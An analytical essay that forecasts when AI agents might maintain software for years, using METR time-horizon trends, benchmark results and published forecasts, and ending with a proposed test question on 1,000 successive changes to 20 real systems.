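By May 2026 few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the strongest models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

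Models did worse where success depends on judgment and feedback is slow. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But models are improving at this kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

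Maintenance includes tasks with checkable answers, such as fixing a double booking on the tennis club's site, and tasks without them, such as deciding where to put the payment rules in the code. The club may not learn for three years whether the agent decided well.

### Twenty-two months to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 22 months, so models would reach a one-year horizon around the start of October 2028.

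The date depends on which stretch of the past continues:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time from 27 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's fit since 2024, as of January 2026 | 18 months | May 2028 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 figure | 22 months | October 2028 |
| 131 days | METR's fit since 2023, as of January 2026 | 27 months | February 2029 |
| 196 days | METR's fit since 2019, as of January 2026 | 40 months | March 2030 |

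An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon is half or twice the measured one, the date moves by one doubling time, or 3.6 months.

People have argued for both slower and faster growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post that followed METR's January update, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months) and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that AI companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep doing so once it took a sizeable share of their computing budget. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. Growth could also speed up if AI accelerates its own development. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, time horizons would reach 2,000 hours after about 17 months, in April 2028.

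All these calculations assume that human hours remain a sensible scale far beyond the tasks METR has tested. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that the scale is uneven even where there are data. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

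### Why a one-year horizon does not date lasting maintenance

METR's horizon is the job length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but a maintainer who fails half the time is useless, however long the jobs are. A maintainer's usefulness depends on how often it fails at short jobs, which METR's curve can roughly estimate. If an ordinary request to the booking site would take a skilled newcomer an hour, an agent with a 27-hour horizon and Opus 4.6's β of 0.6 would fail about 12% of such requests.

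That slope is uncertain. Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks, and these failures flatten the curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which implies a β of about 0.95. With that slope, the same 27-hour agent would fail only 4% of one-hour requests. To keep software healthy 95% of the time, the break rate cannot exceed about 5.3%, so whether today's agents are already under that limit depends on which curve is used.

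The table extends both curves, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months:

| Failure rate on one-hour requests | Horizon needed if β = 0.6 | Date | Horizon needed if β = 0.95 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 hours | July 2027 | 22 hours | Already reached |
| 1% | 2,100 hours | October 2028 | 126 hours | July 2027 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 hours | June 2030 | 1,440 hours | August 2028 |

These dates are illustrations, and the bottom row is close to guesswork. METR declines to report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could swing the result. One of its alternative curves assumes that models fail at least 0.5% of tasks however easy they are, so on that curve they never reach a 0.1% failure rate. The dates still show how much the forecast depends on interpretation, since two defensible readings of the same test results put a 1% failure rate 15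 months apart.

**Low-context tasks.** METR's tasks suit someone who has never seen the project, such as a new hire or freelancer. An agent that starts each request afresh is in much the same position. But newcomers need longer as a codebase ages. If effort rises by 20% a year, as it did for the telephone switching system, a one-hour request would take 3.6 hours after seven years. On the shallower curve, a 27-hour agent's failure rate on that request would rise from 12% to 23%, even if the agent got no worse.

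METR writes its tasks so that a program can grade them. It found that agents' success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result, and its review with open-source maintainers showed the same drop.

Every METR task starts from files that people prepared, and nothing an agent does in one task affects the next. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Seven years of maintenance at one hour per change comes to about 1,750 hours, nearly a working year, but it is neither a single year-long task nor 1,750 independent short ones.

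Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, has made the best argument that the difference is smaller than it looks. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she notes that people nearly always split months-long projects into pieces, so very few tasks are intrinsically a year long. If that holds for projects of any size, agents that consistently handle 80-hour tasks could make progress on all of them, with some agents handing out the work and others keeping good records. Maintenance should be the easiest case, because the work already arrives as separate requests.

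Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into shorter tasks will fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Reliable success would also come later. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, they would succeed at 80-hour tasks half the time by May 2027, but 80% of the time only between late 2027 and May 2028, depending on the curve used.

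### Why do scores on successive changes rise so slowly?

On SlopCodeBench, which tests agents on chains of changes, the share of checkpoints that passed every test rose only from 9.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 16.3% for GPT-6 Astra, over a period in which time horizons would have doubled at least twice. If time horizons predicted maintenance ability, this share should have risen much more steeply.

Some of the contrast comes from the units, because a percentage cannot keep doubling the way a number of hours can. A fairer comparison uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds on any given task by 2ᵝ, which is between 1.5 and 1.9 for the two slopes above. The strict odds on SlopCodeBench rose by a factor of 1.8, which corresponds to roughly one to one and a half doublings of the horizon, so agents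 improved at extending their own code perhaps half as fast as METR's trend suggests. Each score comes from a single run, so the fraction could easily be a third or two-thirds.

Strict scoring makes the scores low, but they rise about as slowly under looser rules. Between the same two models, the odds of passing a checkpoint judged by itself rose by a factor of 1.65, and the odds of passing just the core tests rose by a factor of 1.8.

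The remaining explanations are that the work is hard and that training targets other skills. Newsroom America's summary notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A typical training task for a coding agent probably ends when its tests pass. Such a task doesn't reward the agent for noticing a fault someone else left, or for choosing a structure that will make the work easier ten requests later.

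The evidence on noticing errors fits this explanation well. In *FeatureArc*, Claude Opus 5.5 failed less often than other agents but was no better at noticing its earlier errors, so general improvement apparently reduced failures without improving that skill. Intrinsic difficulty is a less convincing explanation, because agents repaired most of the errors they noticed and almost never left a regression in small programs when they had to keep the accepted tests passing.

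If training is the cause, the gap could close quickly. Hidden tests can grade a chain of twenty changes as easily as a single one, so an AI company could train on such chains next month. Forecasters therefore should not be confident that the slow trend will continue for years. The gap would be harder to close for damage that takes hundreds of changes to appear, because each training attempt would be very long and would be rewarded only at the end.

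### What have forecasters actually predicted?

Published forecasts rarely mention maintenance, so it matters exactly which event each one dates.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and it solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In March, Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

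METR's November measurement of 27 hours is close to her January median and far below her March revision. The comparison makes the revision look slightly worse than it was, because the revision concerned tasks like those in the old suite and METR took the November figure from harder ones. Still, the gap is a warning that one impressive model can lead a careful forecaster to revise too much.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development, with no humans needed, by the end of 2026. In March she thought this was much more likely within three to five years than within the year.

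Forecast timelines shortened abruptly in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers' labour would have to become to double the pace of AI progress. Progress depends on computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra settles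 on about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra writes that if the speed-up feeds on itself, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project revised its dates four days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All its forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August their most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

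The group's methods give medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from using only those simulated futures in the Project's existing model in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The latest comes from extrapolating staff members' own reports of how much faster they work. In the Project's model, an automated coder able to take over an AI project's coding comes before a superhuman researcher, so a superhuman researcher in 2027 implies an automated coder by then.

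There are two reasons to be cautious about these dates. The Project's own model had estimated a chance of under 4% for such a speed-up by November, and its forecasters have not settled why it was wrong. They also revised their dates in response to a report from which Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

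| Forecast | Milestone | Does it imply lasting maintenance? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026: median of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 50% time horizon | No |
| Cotra, March 2026: over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | 50% time horizon | No |
| Cotra, March 2026: 10% by the end of 2026 | AI research and development needs no humans | Partly |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | Partly |
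| AI Futures Project, November 2026: 35–65% before 2028 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Yes |

The automation milestones are partly relevant because a company that relied entirely on AI researchers would also need AI to maintain its code. But failures in research code matter less. Its users are the agents themselves, crashed experiments can be rerun, and nobody's wages depend on it. The company could also discard code every few months. Agents could therefore reach the milestone while still failing to maintain a seven-year-old payroll system with outside users and stored records.

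Only the last milestone covers maintenance by definition. Even reaching it would mean only that AI does the work better than people, which falls short of "indefinitely" because people also give up on systems after about seven years.

### The sceptics

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons exaggerate what agents can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at tasks from their own employees. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derives from benchmarks for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He puts the leading models' horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. (He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a general capabilities index, and its closeness to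 METR's 27 hours is a coincidence.) He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

Some of the employees' tasks may be impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If a fifth of the requests are too vague or need access the agent does not have, no model can reach 80% at any length, and the measured horizon is a poor guide to skill. This objection may justify keeping the time horizon as a measure of skill, but an agent maintaining software would still have to handle vague and half-possible requests, because owners send them.

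*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result. Epoch AI tested six current models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

Dex Horthy's doubts are about design, because he expects agents to keep copying the poor code they find, as they did in HumanLayer's abandoned project. The best reply is that this was a single project and that newer models have surpassed the ones it used. Rules that reject any change that breaks accepted behaviour seem to prevent much of the damage, but Horthy's complaint is mostly about structural problems that tests cannot detect.

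### Will good code stop mattering?

On one view, code decay is a worry only when people have to read the code. Thorsten Ball, a programmer who has worked on the coding agent Amp, writes in *What I believe about the future of software development* (2026) that there is no proof "good code" will matter in the future. He takes good code to mean mostly code that is easy for people to work with, and he expects that people will not be the ones changing it. He also expects code review to disappear, thinks unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code) might too, and predicts that most remaining bugs will come from asking for the wrong thing.

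Much of the evidence supports Ball, since agents have passed about as many tests in messy code as in tidy code. He is probably right that line widths and blank lines will not matter to anyone.

However, his examples are the weak part of the argument. A rule written in three places makes more work for any maintainer, human or not. Agents already used 7 to 8% more tokens in messy repositories before any changes had accumulated. Nobody knows how large that gap would be after a thousand changes, so there is also no proof that structure will not matter.

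Dropping the tests would be a more serious mistake, because agents seldom notice inherited faults on their own. Ball reports that models have written 900 lines of C for a small device that compiled and ran perfectly the first time, and asks why a model that makes no mistakes would need such safeguards. But a 0.1% failure rate would still break something once or twice in seven years, and without tests, users would be the first to find out.

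### A question that forecasters could resolve

A forecast about "indefinite maintenance" cannot be right or wrong until someone says what would count. The following question tries to do so:

*Suppose that before 1 January 2030 an organisation that neither makes nor sells the agent publishes a test on the terms below. Will the agent pass on at least 16 of the 20 systems?*

- **Systems.** The organisers draw 20 programs at random from a list they publish beforehand. Each has real users, at least five years of history and 50,000 to 500,000 lines of code. At least ten are private, so that no model has seen their later versions, and at least five have tests for less than half of their code.
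- **Changes.** Each system gets 1,000 requests in a fixed order that the agent cannot see in advance. They come from the system's real history, reworded as a user would put them. At least 100 adapt the software to changes outside it, including ten upgrades of outside packages that break existing code, and two convert stored data. Every change starts from the agent's own previous version.
- **Permitted help.** People may pay the bills, issue access keys and answer questions about what the software should do. They may report a fault that a user would see, without diagnosing it, and each report counts as a failed change. Nobody may read or edit the code, restore an old version, or write new instructions for a particular system once the test begins. Swapping in a newer general-purpose model is allowed.
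- **Pass criteria.** A system passes if it meets three conditions. All earlier behaviour works and every request so far is complete after at least 95% of the last 250 changes. Those 250 changes cost no more than 1.5 times what the same agent spends on the same requests when it starts from the developers' code. And no data is permanently lost.

A thousand changes is about four years of work at one change per working day. The cost limit is 1.5 because a cost that doubles over a seven-year life of 1,750 changes rises by about half over 1,000 changes. If agents could maintain only half of such systems, they would have about a 0.6% chance of passing on 16 or more of 20.

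The hidden tests must check only what a user or another program can observe from outside, so that an agent does not fail for naming a function differently from the developers. The organisers would also have to retire each old test when a later request deliberately changes the behaviour it checks.

Running the agent would be affordable. The agents in *TheBotCompany* cost about $9 per milestone, and at that price 20,000 changes would come to roughly $180,000, plus about $45,000 for the comparison runs on developers' code. Larger codebases would cost more, and writing trustworthy hidden tests for 20,000 requests would probably cost far more than the model fees.

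That expense is why the question is conditional. Without the opening "suppose", a forecaster who thought agents would be ready by 2028 might still reasonably answer no, because they expected nobody to pay for the test. The organisers could also publish results at 100 and 300 changes. Forecasters could then check their predictions within months, and see whether the failure rate at change 300 matched what they had extrapolated from change 100.
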